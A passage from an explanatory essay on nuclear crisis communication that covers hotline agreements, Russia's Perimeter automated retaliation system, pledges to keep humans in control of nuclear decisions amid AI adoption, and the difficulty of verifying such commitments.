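| United States and North Korea | None | None |

France and Britain signed agreements with Moscow in 1976 and 1977 that resemble the 1971 one. Most of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states still have no such agreement. Some of these pairs, such as Britain and France, are allies and hardly need one, but others, such as the United States and China, are not. American and Chinese leaders and defence officials have had direct telephone lines for years. Either government can use these lines to ask about an explosion or an intrusion, but neither has promised to volunteer the information.

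A promise to consult can fail even when the countries have a hotline. When an Indian missile accidentally landed in Pakistan in March 2022, the two countries had military hotlines and an agreement to notify each other of missile tests. India still took two days to admit the launch publicly, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. The agreement covered ballistic missiles, and this was a cruise missile. The military hotline worked better in May 2025, when senior officers from both countries used it to arrange a ceasefire.

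Gottemoeller and Zhukov want Britain, France and China to set up their own centres and join a network with the United States and Russia. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had proposed in June 2023 that all five exchange notices of missile launches. Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect China to need persuading, since its government is not used to routine messages that leaders do not constantly supervise. The network would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. It would also give a third party with a centre a trusted channel for false information, so members would have to remember that a message sent over a secure line could still be false.

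### Why a message needs a reader who can wait

A report made before an attack is better evidence of innocence than a denial afterwards. Suppose, hypothetically, that an explosion has left American leaders 90 per cent sure that Russia was responsible, and the only other suspect is a third party. An hour earlier, Russia had reported under Article 3 that somebody was tampering with its warning system. Suppose also that Russia would detect and report such tampering in 30 per cent of cases where a third party was to blame, and would send a false report as cover in 5 per cent of cases where it was planning an attack itself. The report then lowers the odds of Russian guilt from 9:1 to 1.5:1, or from 90 to 60 per cent. With that much doubt, most leaders would want to know more before starting a nuclear war.

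The report would not affect a fixed trigger rule, and none of Perimeter's reported conditions depends on what Washington has told Moscow. An engineer could add a condition that stops the system from firing if the suspected country sends an authenticated denial, but a real attacker would then send one too, and the system would no longer deter anybody. The engineer could try to program a test for false denials, but an attacker who discovered the test could write a message that passed it. Smith's question to Semenov in 1970 applies more strongly to an automated system, because a leader who launches on warning might at least take a telephone call.

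The message might also fail to arrive. Article 1 of the 1987 agreement requires each country to put its centre in its capital, so in Barrett's scenario the explosion that cuts off Perimeter's bunker could also destroy the Russian centre or its links to the military. The United States might send an accurate message within minutes about the bomb near its own capital, but it would not reach the one person in Russia who needed to read it. A second centre outside the capital, with its own line to the reserve command post, would reduce this danger, but only if the officers at that post had the authority to refuse a launch.

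### Pledges to keep humans in control

The United States promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China's leader had joined an American president in saying so. They did not define control or set up any way to verify it.

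American law is slightly more specific. A bill introduced in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House would have barred federal money for any system that let AI launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from commanders and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. Validating messages would help against a forged launch order, but not against forged evidence that leads a president to give a genuine one.

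Agreement at the United Nations has been harder to reach. In late 2025 well over a hundred states supported a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Those talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, and any regulations they produce might not cover nuclear command systems.

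None of these pledges or laws deals with third-party provocation. They would rule out the fully automatic system that Belyakov wanted in 1985, but they allow AI in the rest of the command system. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) reports that the five long-established nuclear powers already use some form of AI in their command systems, and warns that fear of falling behind could push them to add newer models before anyone has shown that they are reliable. A president who acts on a forged assessment from such a model would still be in full control of the decision in Biden and Xi's sense.

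### What verification would require

Inspectors could check compliance with New START because missiles and bombers are large objects that people can count, whereas a trigger rule consists of software, wiring and orders. To verify that a state has no automated retaliation system, inspectors would have to trace every path from the sensors to the launch order and confirm that each one requires a person to act. They would also have to confirm that the software in use was the software they had examined, and make surprise visits to check for later changes. If Khalin is right that Perimeter can switch between an "automated" and an "automatic" mode, Russia could pass an inspection in one mode and switch to the other afterwards.

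Hardware would be easier to check than software. An inspector could see that a launch circuit has a physical gap that only a hand-turned key can close. But inspecting the key would not show whether the officer who turns it may refuse. Inspectors would also need to read the officer's orders and watch him in exercises, including some where the right decision was not to launch.

No nuclear state is likely to allow such inspections soon, because the inspectors would learn how to cut its chain of command. If a detailed description of the system leaked, a third party could also use it to find weak points. A state that actually leaves the decision to people has somewhat less to lose from an inspection, because it would reveal no set of conditions that an outsider could meet to trigger a launch.

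Researchers have therefore looked for steps that don't require inspection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), sponsored by the US State Department, proposes confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest crisis communication exercises where the United States and Russia would show the other three powers how an urgent message gets from a centre to the people who need it. The two countries could base one exercise on Article 3, simulating an intruder in both warning systems and a bomb of unknown origin. They would learn how long each government took to admit that somebody had tampered with its sensors, and whether the officer who received the other side's report had the authority to hold fire.
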